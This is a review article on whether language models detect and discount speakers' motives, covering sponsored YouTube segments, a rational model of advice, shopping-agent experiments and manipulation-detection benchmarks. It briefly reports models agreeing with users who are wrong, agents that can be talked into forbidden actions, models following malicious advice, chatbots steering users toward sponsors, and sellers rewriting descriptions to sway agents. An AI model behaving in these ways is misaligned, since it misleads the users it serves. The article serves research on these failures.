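# Whether language models recognize the intent behind persuasive and manipulative text

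## What it means to recognize the intent behind a message

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, summarize documents and, increasingly, carry out tasks for users. Much of the text they process comes from people who want something, such as advertisers, campaigners, scientists defending a result and, occasionally, fraudsters. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test whether the models recognize this, and whether doing so changes the models' conclusions.

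In a sponsored segment of a YouTube video, the host of a cooking channel might praise a VPN, a service that hides a customer's internet traffic from onlookers. He says he uses it every day, calls it the best on the market, mentions that it costs four dollars a month and reads out a discount code. The VPN company pays him to say this. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used real segments of this kind as test material.

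A careful viewer can discount the host's praise without deciding that he is lying. The host may well like the product, but he would have praised it for the fee anyway, so his praise is weak evidence that the product is good. Other parts of the segment, such as the price, are more reliable. Anyone can check the price, and a host who got it wrong would annoy his sponsor. So the viewer accepts the price, sets aside "best on the market", and looks for a review by someone who paid for the product.

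This interpretation has four steps. First, the viewer infers the host's aim, which is to sell subscriptions. Second, she can state that aim if asked. This is called detection, a term that also covers pointing out a flaw in a text. Third, she gives the praise less weight when she estimates how good the product is, which is called discounting. Fourth, she acts on her lowered estimate by not clicking the link or by reading further before she pays.

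A model can recognize the intent behind a message without adjusting its judgment. It might state, when asked, that the host has a financial interest, and still rate the VPN as highly as if he had none. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, call this kind of gap "detection without discounting", though they study bad statistics rather than paid praise. A low rating doesn't show that the model took the sponsorship into account either, since it might come from a low opinion of VPNs in general. A model's actions also need to be checked separately from its answers. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, study both because nobody knew whether a model that gives way in conversation would also give way when it can change a customer's account.

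Detection is the easiest of these to test, but probably also the easiest to overrate, because a question such as "does this speaker have a reason to exaggerate?" prompts the reader to consider something they were supposed to think of unaided.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Working out what the host wants takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to explain, predict or influence behavior. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied what chimpanzees infer about others. They called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict what others will do. Their list of example mental states begins with purpose or intention and includes belief further down.

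The best-known test, however, is about belief. The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism* describes the version that the psychologist Uta Frith and her colleagues used, with two dolls named Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. A child who keeps track of what Sally believes says the basket, rather than the box where the marble actually is. Most non-autistic children answer this way by the age of four. Any test that uses a story about a character whose belief is out of date is called a false-belief test.

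Researchers have given many such stories to language models. In *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nguyen (2025) finds mixed evidence that the models have a robust theory of mind, and researchers dispute what a correct answer shows. He also notes that most available tests only require models to answer questions.

Spotting a sales pitch differs from following the Sally-Anne story, because Sally wants nothing from the child who hears the story and nobody in it is trying to change the child's mind. The host of the sponsored segment is trying to change what the viewer herself believes.

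### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) starts from a conflict of interest in ordinary talk. Listeners want information that is true and relevant, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener and do best by saying whatever is most likely to produce it, true or false. Without a defense against this, listening would do people more harm than good. That defense is epistemic vigilance, the capacity to judge both the source and the content of a message before believing it.

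Some claims can be judged by their content alone. A logical proof is believable even from a liar, and nobody can truthfully say aloud "I am mute". Most claims are less clear-cut, so a listener has to compare them with what she already believes. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so either Gil is not a doctor or Lucy is less reliable than you thought.

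The two questions about the source are whether the speaker is competent, meaning she has genuine information on the topic, and whether she is benevolent, meaning she intends to share it honestly with this audience. Sperber and his coauthors give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. She knows just as much about prints when she is selling, but her motive has changed.

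Motivational vigilance is the part of vigilance that deals with motives. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, a psychological study of how people treat recommendations, splits it into two interacting components. Intentions are how much the speaker cares about the listener's welfare relative to her own, and incentives are what she would gain if the listener followed her advice. If a close friend and a stranger recommend the same credit card, and each will get a $100 referral bonus if you sign up, their incentives are identical. The friend's advice still deserves more weight, because the friend also cares whether the card suits you. The study formalizes this reasoning in a model of a motivated speaker, which later researchers have used as a standard for evaluating language models.

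A speaker's competence and motive are easy to confuse in practice. A cooking host probably knows little about internet security, so a viewer could distrust his praise for a security product without considering that he was paid. To isolate motivational vigilance, an experimenter has to keep the speaker's apparent knowledge fixed and vary only what the speaker stands to gain.

Vigilance against deception does seem to need a demanding form of theory of mind. Sperber and colleagues describe the thought required as "She believes that not-P but wants me to believe that P". The listener has to represent both what the speaker believes and what she intends the listener to believe. Vigilance toward the paid host takes a slightly simpler thought, that he would say this whatever he believed. The two abilities also seem to develop together in children. At around four, when they begin to pass the standard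 false-belief test, they also become much more selective about whom to trust.

Sperber and colleagues think it has become less plausible that grasping false belief makes a child vigilant, because in nonverbal tests, infants in their second year already seem to expect people to act on false beliefs. They suggest two other explanations. Both changes at age four might come from a third development, such as better executive function, the set of abilities behind planning and self-control. Or growing vigilance might come first, and help children pass the Sally-Anne test by leading them to notice parts of the story that they used to miss.

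Even in children, a false-belief score alone does not show how well someone resists deception. There is less basis for that inference with language models, because they do not develop abilities on the same schedule as children. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models weigh sources, explicitly does not assume that models share people's psychological mechanisms.

A listener can be vigilant without being suspicious. Sperber and colleagues write that vigilance "is the opposite of blind trust", not of trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people can move at close quarters without fear of collision because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. A vigilant listener likewise accepts most of what she hears, including good advice from people with something to gain.

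Basta and colleagues apply this point to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. An agent that gives in to every challenge can be talked into wrong answers and forbidden actions, but one that never gives in cannot be corrected when it has made a mistake. Tests of vigilance therefore need to include honest speakers, because a model that discounts every recommendation would look perfectly vigilant if all the recommenders were dishonest.

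Understanding a message is also different from accepting it. A listener can understand what a speaker means without believing it. When a user asks for a summary of the sponsored segment, a model that attributes the claims to the host has understood them without being credulous. It becomes credulous if it then treats "the host calls it the best VPN" as "it is the best VPN" when making a recommendation.

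### Persuasion, manipulation and engineered framing

Wanting to change someone's mind is not objectionable in itself. A host who discloses his fee and gives checkable reasons for preferring one VPN is persuading his audience. A working definition of manipulation is influence that works by misleading the target or bypassing their judgment, often while hiding the speaker's aim. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several rival accounts.

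Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. An obvious objection is that nagging and guilt trips can be manipulative even though they happen in plain sight. Radim Belohrad argues instead that the manipulator hides the intention behind the influence, not necessarily the influence itself, and always projects aims other than his real ones. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while ruining him, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the whole household knows what the teenager wants.

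Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. For Claudia Mills, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King focus instead on pressure short of coercion, as when an unconvinced patient takes a drug to avoid upsetting the doctor. Some writers consider either trickery or pressure sufficient for manipulation. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover every case.

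The disagreement matters for experiments on language models. If manipulation depends on hiding the speaker's intention, then a reader who recognizes the intention is much harder to manipulate. But pressure can work even when the target sees what is happening. How well a model handles disguised advertisements therefore may not predict how well it handles a user who keeps insisting.

Engineered framing is wording, selection or presentation chosen to lead the reader to a conclusion the evidence does not support. It can be done without a false statement. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Both figures report the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate. The VPN host might also mislead by selection, describing the low monthly price accurately but leaving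 out that it triples after a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person may manipulate others even with purely accurate information, by choosing what to present.

A reader who checks such a text one sentence at a time will find nothing wrong, so she has to ask what is missing and who decided to leave it out. It is also hard to say where innocent framing ends, because the surgeon has to give one of the two figures first. Some framing is unavoidable, but that does not excuse every use of it. In the encyclopedia's comparison, passengers on a packed subway car are bound to jostle one another, but one man deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door.

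### Two expectations about language models

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes a respectable argument that language models should be good at recognizing intent. A writer's beliefs *B* and desires *D* give rise to an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention produces an utterance *U*. A model is trained only on *U*, to predict the next word, but inferring the writer's beliefs, desires and intention helps it predict well. For example, how a writer continues "the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" depends on what else a believer in sentient rutabagas is likely to believe.

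Andreas uses product reviews as an example. A large collection of reviews contains many contradictions because buyers disagree, but each review is usually consistent because one person wrote it to praise or complain. A model that works out which the writer intended will predict the rest of the review better. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of such mental states, and that these representations then shape what the models write. The same reasoning extends to paid praise, which has its own patterns, such as leaving out complaints and ending with a discount code. On this view, a model trained on vast amounts of human writing ought to have learned how motives shape what people say.

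Andreas's argument is fairly strong evidence that models infer a speaker's aim, but much weaker evidence that they discount the message accordingly. The most likely continuation of a sales pitch is more sales pitch, so a model could represent the salesman very accurately and still continue in his voice. To learn how a skeptical customer responds, it would need text from the customer's side, such as complaints, exposés, and jokes about advertisements. The web has plenty of that text, but the argument does not depend on it.

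Later training gives a reason to expect the opposite. After the initial training on text, developers usually train a model further on human preferences, in which people compare its answers and the model learns to produce the kind they like. Wu and colleagues observe that this training prioritizes following instructions and satisfying the user, and not necessarily monitoring incentives and truth. A model that has learned to go along with the text it is given may take a sales pitch at face value. Basta and colleagues also note that models trained this way tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

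It is less clear how far the worry extends. Pleasing the user gives a model no reason to please the cooking host, and a user who asks whether the VPN is any good would presumably want a straight answer. For a model to become credulous toward third parties as a result, either its deference would have to spread from the user to whatever text the user supplies, or the people who judge its answers would have to be poor judges of evidence. Pradhan and Goley discuss the second possibility. They note that non-experts think better of research when it contains meaningless equations, so a model trained on human preferences may learn to reward the appearance of rigor over the substance.

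The two expectations differ mainly in how much a model would discount a message because of the speaker's motive. Under the first, it would do so roughly as much as a sensible person does, while under the second it would hardly do so at all, even if it could name the motive when asked. Researchers can test this by keeping the claim fixed, changing only what the speaker stands to gain, and comparing the model's answers.

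## Paid recommendations and speakers with something to gain

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether language models weigh a speaker's motives. They used a guessing game in which one player can mislead the other, short stories about people who earn money by recommending something, and 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube. The models did fairly well on the game and the stories but badly on the YouTube segments. Some of that drop probably comes from how the researchers scored the answers.

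### Advice and spied answers

The game comes from an experiment that Watson and Morgan ran on people. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more blue circles there are than yellow ones. Player 1 sees easy pictures. Player 2 sees harder pictures with the same answers, makes a guess, and then receives a number from Player 1 before giving a final answer. Sometimes the number is advice that Player 1 chose to send, and it may be a lie. At other times Player 2 "spies" Player 1's actual answer, which deserves more weight because Player 1 did not choose to reveal it.

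The payoffs determine whether Player 1 has a reason to lie. In the cooperative version, both players earn a dollar for every question that either of them gets right. In the competitive version, only the player with more correct answers earns anything.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played against a copy of itself. People had two seconds per picture. A time limit wouldn't make the task harder for a model, so Wu and colleagues added distracting shapes to the models' pictures and raised the color saturation. GPT-4o's first guesses were right less than 20% of the time, compared with about 40% for Claude and 55% for people.

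Both models moved further toward a spied answer than toward deliberate advice, and further when the players were cooperating than when they were competing. People showed the same pattern, though on average they moved only slightly further toward a spied answer (37% of the way) than toward advice (34%). When Wu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before revising, the models usually moved more than 60% of the way. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning can increase trust in whatever the other player supplies. That may be right, but the models' own guesses were mostly wrong and the other player saw easier pictures, so the models had good reason to rely on the other player more than people did.

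The instructions also told Player 2 that spying always shows the opponent's real guess and that advice need not be honest, so a model could pass just by believing the instructions. The effect of the payoffs is better evidence of vigilance, because the instructions never stated that a competitor gains by misleading Player 2.

### A rational model of a speaker with motives

The game shows that motives affect the models' answers, but not whether they affect them by the right amount. To judge that, Wu and colleagues used the model of a motivated speaker from *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, by Kerem Oktar, Theodore Sumers and Thomas Griffiths. All three also worked on the language-model study.

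The model starts with what the speaker wants. Suppose the listener gets a benefit *L* from following the advice, which is negative if the advice is bad, and the speaker gets a reward *S*, such as a commission. The speaker cares about both. Her benevolence, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance:

joint reward = λ × *L* + (1 − λ) × *S*

At λ = 1 she cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about herself.

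Next she chooses what to say. She imagines a naive listener who takes advice at face value, and works out the joint reward that each possible utterance would bring. The higher the reward, the more likely she is to choose that utterance:

probability of an utterance ∝ exp(β × expected joint reward)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", exp is the exponential function, and β describes how consistently she pursues her aim. At β = 0 she picks her words at random. When β is large, she almost always picks the words that serve her best.

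The real listener is less naive than the one she imagines. He knows how she chooses her words and reasons backward from what she said, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For each possible value of *L*, he asks how likely she would have been to give this advice, and multiplies that by how probable the value seemed beforehand:

probability of *L* after the advice ∝ probability of the advice given *L*, *S* and λ × prior probability of *L*

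If he is also unsure what she earns or how much she cares about him, he averages over the possibilities.

For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be good (worth +1 to the listener) or bad (worth −1). Not buying is worth 0 to both the speaker and the listener. The speaker can recommend the product or advise against it, and she imagines a naive listener who does as she says. With β = 1, she recommends the product with probability exp(*J*) / (exp(*J*) + 1), where *J* is the joint reward from a purchase.

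A friend with benevolence 0.9 and no commission recommends a good product (*J* = 0.9) 71% of the time and a bad one (*J* = −0.9) 29% of the time. The product was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, so her recommendation raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.29), or 71%.

A stranger has benevolence 0.2 and earns a commission worth 2. If the product is good, *J* is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, and she recommends it 86% of the time. If it is bad, *J* is −0.2 + 1.6 = 1.4, and she still recommends it 80% of the time. Her recommendation raises the chance that the product is good to only 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.80), or 52%.

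The stranger recommends good products more often than the friend does. Her advice is nearly worthless because she recommends bad ones almost as often. Swapping the commissions around shows how the two motives interact:

| Speaker | Commission | Recommends it if good | Recommends it if bad | Chance it is good, given the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend (λ = 0.9) | 0 | 71% | 29% | 71% |
| Friend (λ = 0.9) | 2 | 75% | 33% | 69% |
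| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 0 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 2 | 86% | 80% | 52% |

The commission lowers the stranger's credibility by about three points and the friend's by less than two. At a commission of 10, the stranger's advice would give the listener no information, while the friend's would still raise the chance to 62%.

A payment can make a speaker more credible. The stranger might get her commission only if the product turns out to be good, perhaps because the seller takes it back when a customer returns the purchase. She then has little reason to push a bad product, and her recommendation raises the chance that the product is good to 66%, higher than if she earned no commission.

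Oktar and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment with 626 people in the United States. Its predictions correlated between 0.94 and 0.99 with participants' average judgments. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) However, a much cruder rule, which subtracts the size of the payment from the speaker's benevolence, did about as well. The model and the rule each explained roughly 32% of the variation in individual answers.

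To separate the rational model from the subtraction rule, they ran another experiment, with 555 people, in which speaker and listener gained together. In one scenario, the credit card company split its referral bonus equally between them. People believed the recommendation more as the bonus grew, as the rational model predicts. The subtraction rule predicts the opposite, and its correlation with people's judgments was negative in all three scenarios.

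### Sixteen recommenders

Wu and colleagues gave language models the stories from the experiment with separate rewards. In one, someone recommends the DoubleCash credit card and shares a sign-up link. The 16 versions of this speaker combine four relationships (romantic partner, close friend, neighbor or stranger) with four referral bonuses ($0, $10, $100 or $1,000). In a medical story, the speaker is a doctor who has accepted up to $10,000 from the maker of a drug called Zorcidac. The doctors range from one the patient found online to the patient's mother. In a real-estate story, the speaker is an agent who earns a commission of 1% to 20%.

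For each speaker, the language model rated from 0 to 100 how good the card, drug or house was likely to be. In separate conversations, it rated how much the speaker cared about the listener and how much the payment would mean to the speaker. Wu and colleagues fed these two ratings into the rational model and checked how well its predictions correlated with the language model's quality ratings. They also compared the quality ratings with people's ratings. Each language model answered as the person receiving the advice and also as an assistant to a user who had received it.

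| Model | Fit to the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B (Meta) | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI, reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (OpenAI, reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (Meta, small) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
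| Llama 3.2-3B (Meta, small) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3-4B (Google, small) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The large models without built-in reasoning did well on both measures. Agreement with people matters because the fit to the rational model measures only whether a language model is consistent with its own ratings of the speakers. A language model that rated strangers as devoted and mothers as purely selfish would fit perfectly if it discounted what mothers said accordingly. GPT-4o's ratings, however, tracked people's almost exactly.

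The fit is weaker evidence that language models reason as the rational model does. In these stories the speaker's gain is unrelated to the listener's, and in that case the subtraction rule does as well as Bayesian inference. A language model could have scored highly by counting closeness in the speaker's favor and money against. Wu and colleagues noticed that the large models' answers were closer to people's than the rational model's predictions were, and suggest that the large models had picked up human heuristics or biases. Subtraction would be an obvious candidate. Repeating the experiment with a bonus shared between speaker and listener would test this, because a model that still trusted the speaker less for the bonus would be applying a rule of thumb.

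A correlation also doesn't measure how much a model lowers its rating when the speaker is paid. A model that rated the card 81 on a friend's word and 80 on a paid stranger's, with the gaps between the other speakers scaled in proportion, would still get a perfect correlation. These results therefore show that the large models rank recommenders sensibly, but not whether a commission lowers their rating of the product as much as it should.

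The setup also made ranking fairly easy. Wu and colleagues asked about all 16 speakers in one conversation, so the model saw the same story repeatedly with only the relationship and the amount of money changed, which made those two facts very prominent. People in the original study also judged every combination, so the comparison with them is fair, but neither experiment tests whether a reader would think about the bonus unprompted.

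Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, fit less well. DeepSeek-R1's fit averaged 0.33, but it was 0.79 when the model was the listener itself and −0.14 when it was assisting a user. Wu and colleagues describe the latter result as complete insensitivity to trustworthiness and incentives. That seems too strong, because R1's ratings of product quality as an assistant still correlated 0.45 with people's. The poor fit may instead come from odd assessments of the speakers and payments. When the researchers put R1's assessments of these into the rational model, its predictions correlated only 0.16 with people's judgments, compared with about 0.9 when they used the large models' assessments.

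The experiment also put reasoning models at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues limited them to 750 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and a reasoning model can easily use that many before it reaches an answer. To save money, they also sampled these models only 10 times per condition, compared with 40 or more for most others, so the results are noisier. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step made no significant difference in these stories. These results give little support to the conclusion that reasoning makes a model gullible. However, *Under the Influence* (2026) offers separate evidence on advisors with hidden aims: models that reasoned very well about a task still followed malicious advice about it.

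### Sponsored segments on YouTube

The stories state the bonus explicitly and contain few other details. A real advertisement may mention the payment only in passing, during a minute of enthusiastic talk about features and discounts. Wu and colleagues therefore drew 300 videos at random from SponsorBlock, a database that viewers use to skip sponsored segments, and took the transcript of each segment along with the video's title and the channel's name and description. GPT-4o rewrote the transcripts to remove brand names, so that the models' judgments would depend on the pitch and not on prior information about the product.

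GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then gave the same three ratings as before: how good the product was compared with alternatives, how valuable the deal was to the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about the viewer. Each model answered both as the viewer and as an assistant, with and without written reasoning in each role.

The fit to the rational model fell sharply, ranging from −0.01 to 0.19 across the twelve combinations. GPT-4o, which had reached about 0.9 on the stories, scored no higher than 0.12.

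Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives." The fit rose in all twelve combinations, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. The highest fit was 0.31, up from −0.01, for GPT-4o answering a user directly, but at that level the rational model still accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

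The wording of the reminder mattered. The researchers tested two other reminders on GPT-4o, one asking what the speaker was trying to achieve and one asking whether the recommendation might be biased. Both usually helped less than naming intentions and incentives, and the question about the speaker's goals had no effect when GPT-4o answered without written reasoning.

Short advertisements produced a better fit than long ones. With the reminder, GPT-4o as a viewer scored 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and 0.00 on the longest. Wu and colleagues conclude that extra material distracts models from the speaker's motives. That is plausible, but each quarter contains only about 75 segments, so chance alone can easily shift a correlation by 0.1. The difference between Llama's scores of 0.18 and 0.08 in the same comparison could well be noise.

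### Reasons the fit may have fallen

Another possible explanation, besides distraction, is that the YouTubers' motives hardly differ. The speakers in the stories range from a mother with no commission to a stranger with a large one, whereas every YouTuber in the sample is a stranger with a sponsor. If their motives are that similar, a model's ratings have little variation to correlate with, however well the model understands those motives.

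Statisticians call this restriction of range, and a standard formula gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose the fit would be 0.9 if motives varied as widely as they do in the stories, and that the scatter in the ratings unrelated to motive stays the same. If motives varied only a fifth as much, the fit would fall to about 0.38. If they varied a tenth as much, it would fall to about 0.20. Restriction of range could therefore explain much of the drop, but it would have to be severe to explain all of it.

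It seems to have been severe in places. When Wu and colleagues compared short and long transcripts, 6 of the 24 correlations were zero when calculated to about fifteen decimal places, which almost never happens with real measurements. The most likely cause is that the rational model made the same prediction for every segment in the group, because the language model had rated all the YouTubers and all the deals about alike. Oktar and colleagues rounded people's ratings of benevolence to the nearest tenth and of payments to the nearest quarter. If Wu and colleagues did the same, small differences between YouTubers would have disappeared. A zero of this kind indicates that the predictions did not vary enough to test the language model's vigilance, so it should not count as a failure.

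Differences between the products are another complication. All 16 speakers in a story recommend the same card, but the advertisements promote everything from VPNs to vitamin powders. A sensible viewer would rate some products higher than others because of what the host says, including claims that can be checked. The rational model doesn't account for these differences, so a viewer who judged the products well could get a low score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem, suggesting that the language models may have taken into account how competent the speaker seemed. They also had no human ratings of the advertisements, and those ratings might have fitted the rational model badly too.

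The effect of the reminder is the best evidence that the models overlooked something. If the YouTubers' motives had been identical, a reminder to consider motives could not have improved the fit. But the researchers attached the reminder to all three questions. Bringing up the sponsorship each time might have made the answers more consistent with each other, whether or not the model's judgments of the products improved.

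A better fit also doesn't show that the reminder made the models more discerning, since the correlation would look the same if they had also marked down every product equally. Warnings can have that effect. When Pradhan and Goley told models to check the statistics in a set of sources, the models that lost trust in impossible figures also lost trust in valid ones. The YouTube test could not detect this kind of general suspicion because it contained no unpaid praise. A stronger version would show a model the same transcript twice, once with the sponsorship disclosed and once with a note that the host had bought the product himself, and measure how much the rating changed.

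### Newer models

All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and several generations have replaced them since. No one seems to have published a repeat of the YouTube test on the models of late 2026. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapted all three experiments to language teaching, with tutors in place of advertisers, and reports a correlation of 0.96 with human judgments for its own prompting method. But it too used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. It also relies for theoretical support on studies of fault diagnosis in computer networks, which have little to do with teachers' motives, and the paper deserves little weight.

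The best evidence on newer models concerns a source's reliability rather than its motive. *What Counts as Evidence?* presented models with two sources that disagreed, one of which had a better record of being right. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record. In separate conversations, they asked it which account to believe, then swapped the records and asked again. A model that relies on the records should then believe the other source.

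Nearly all the stronger models scored 99% to 100% at naming the more reliable source, but they differed widely in whether they used that knowledge. Swapping the sources' records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, Kimi-K2.6's by 88, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B's by none. GPT-5.4 responded much more to whether reports rested on independent evidence, which is reasonable but doesn't explain why it gave so little weight to the sources' records when nothing else had changed.

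A speaker with an excellent record can still be selling something, so these numbers are no substitute for a test of motives. But they make it risky to assume that newer models no longer have this problem just because they are more capable, or that a result for one current model applies to another.

Some later research on advertising puts the model in the host's position. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when the interests of the user and an advertiser conflict. The sponsorship is set out in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which reproduces that study, reports that a user can defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models with a request of about thirty tokens.

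This tests loyalty more than vigilance, because the model does not have to work out that anybody has a motive. The result still matters for users. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Salvi et al., 2026) reports experiments with 2,012 people in which active persuasion in conversation led far more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary placement in search results did.

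### Shopping agents

An AI agent that shops for a user is again in the viewer's position, and its purchases show how it responds to advertising. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to study this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose something that would suit a typical person, and the model put one product in the cart.

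The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled positions, varied prices and ratings, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Sponsored products were therefore no better or worse on average than unsponsored ones, so any difference in sales had to come from the label. The YouTube test lacks this control.

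All three agents were less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored". For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the label reduced the rate to 8.9% for Claude, 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 7.9% for Gemini. The estimates imply that the label lowers a product's chance of being chosen about as much as a 9% to 17% price increase would. The effect also appeared when the agents received the products as a plain data list instead of a web page. So these agents give less weight to advertising without a reminder, both when they act and when they give ratings.

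It is harder to say whether the discount is the right size. A sponsored listing means that a seller paid for visibility, which is a weaker reason for doubt than a host praising a product for money. The experiment had no human shoppers for comparison. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reviews this line of work and cautions that a model's choice of product does not measure what the buyer gains from it.

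The discount is also small compared with the advantage a sponsor can buy. Stores sell advertisers prominent positions, and the agents strongly preferred the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving up from the bottom row helped a seller about as much as halving the price. An advertiser who paid for that position would gain far more from it than they lost from the label. With Gemini, the position would do little more than offset the label.

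The agents were much less wary of the store itself. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the same 10% chance to 24% for Claude, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini. A store has its own financial reasons for promoting one product over another, so a vigilant shopper would want to know how it awards the badge. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) similarly concludes from these results that agents may discount conventional advertising labels while giving extra weight to signals that look organic or authoritative. The agents may have learned to treat the word "sponsored" as a bad sign without learning to consider who profits from other labels. However, such badges often do go to popular, well-rated products, and human shoppers respond to them too.

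Sellers can also influence an agent without any label by rewriting the product description. Allouah and colleagues had a second model edit one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent. The second model could see how well competing products had been selling and was told not to invent features. The edits raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the edits made no significant difference, but one raised a phone case's share by 24 percentage points with Gemini. Some of these gains may reflect clearer descriptions, which would help an honest buyer. The experiment cannot separate those gains from ones that came from using wording the agent tends to favor.

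## Naming manipulation in conversations and hidden aims in text

A shopping agent that passes over sponsored products has reacted to a motive, even if it couldn't name one. In most research on manipulation, researchers instead show a model a text and ask directly whether someone in it is manipulating someone else. This measures whether the model detects manipulation, but not whether it then discounts what the manipulator says. Pradhan and Goley found that models can notice a flaw when asked about it alone and still ignore it in a larger task.

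Language models score poorly at recognizing manipulation. On the best-known set of dialogues, models released in 2025 do only a few percentage points better than a program that always answers "yes". The labels are part of the problem, because people disagree about what manipulation is.

### Film dialogues

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,000 two-character conversations from film scripts. It defines mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception "for the manipulator's benefit". Seventeen students labeled the conversations, with three students assigned to each. They decided whether the conversation contained manipulation, which of 11 techniques the manipulator used (such as denial, intimidation or playing the victim), and which of five vulnerabilities the manipulator exploited (such as naivety or low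 self-esteem).

The students' answers to the first question had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With this mix of labels, that means two students gave the same answer for about 83% of dialogues. All three agreed on 2,915 dialogues, and much of the later work uses only those. About 69% of these dialogues are manipulative, so a program that always answers "yes" is right that often.

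OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did worse than that program. Given no examples, it classified 66% of the dialogues correctly. It missed about a third of the manipulative dialogues in the test, and across the whole unanimous set it wrongly flagged 312 of the 899 harmless ones. Meta's Llama-2-13B reached 70%, but only by calling almost everything manipulative, including 879 of the 899 harmless dialogues. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake general nastiness, such as swearing, for manipulation.

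The researchers chose the harmless dialogues by searching film scripts for phrases and patterns typical of manipulation. These dialogues therefore resembled manipulation more than ordinary talk does, and the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary talk. Naming the technique was even harder. GPT-4 Turbo picked exactly the right set of techniques for 11% of the manipulative dialogues, and for 22% after seeing two examples.

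### Newer models and other conversations

In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 583 of the unanimous dialogues to more recent models. They also fine-tuned several small models, training them further on labeled dialogues. The last column below is calculated from the figures they report.

| Model | Accuracy | Manipulative dialogues caught | Harmless dialogues flagged |
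|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Chat (OpenAI) | 73% | 96% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 74% | 99% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 75% | 92% | 64% |
| MiniCPM3-4B (small, fine-tuned) | 79% | 90% | 47% |

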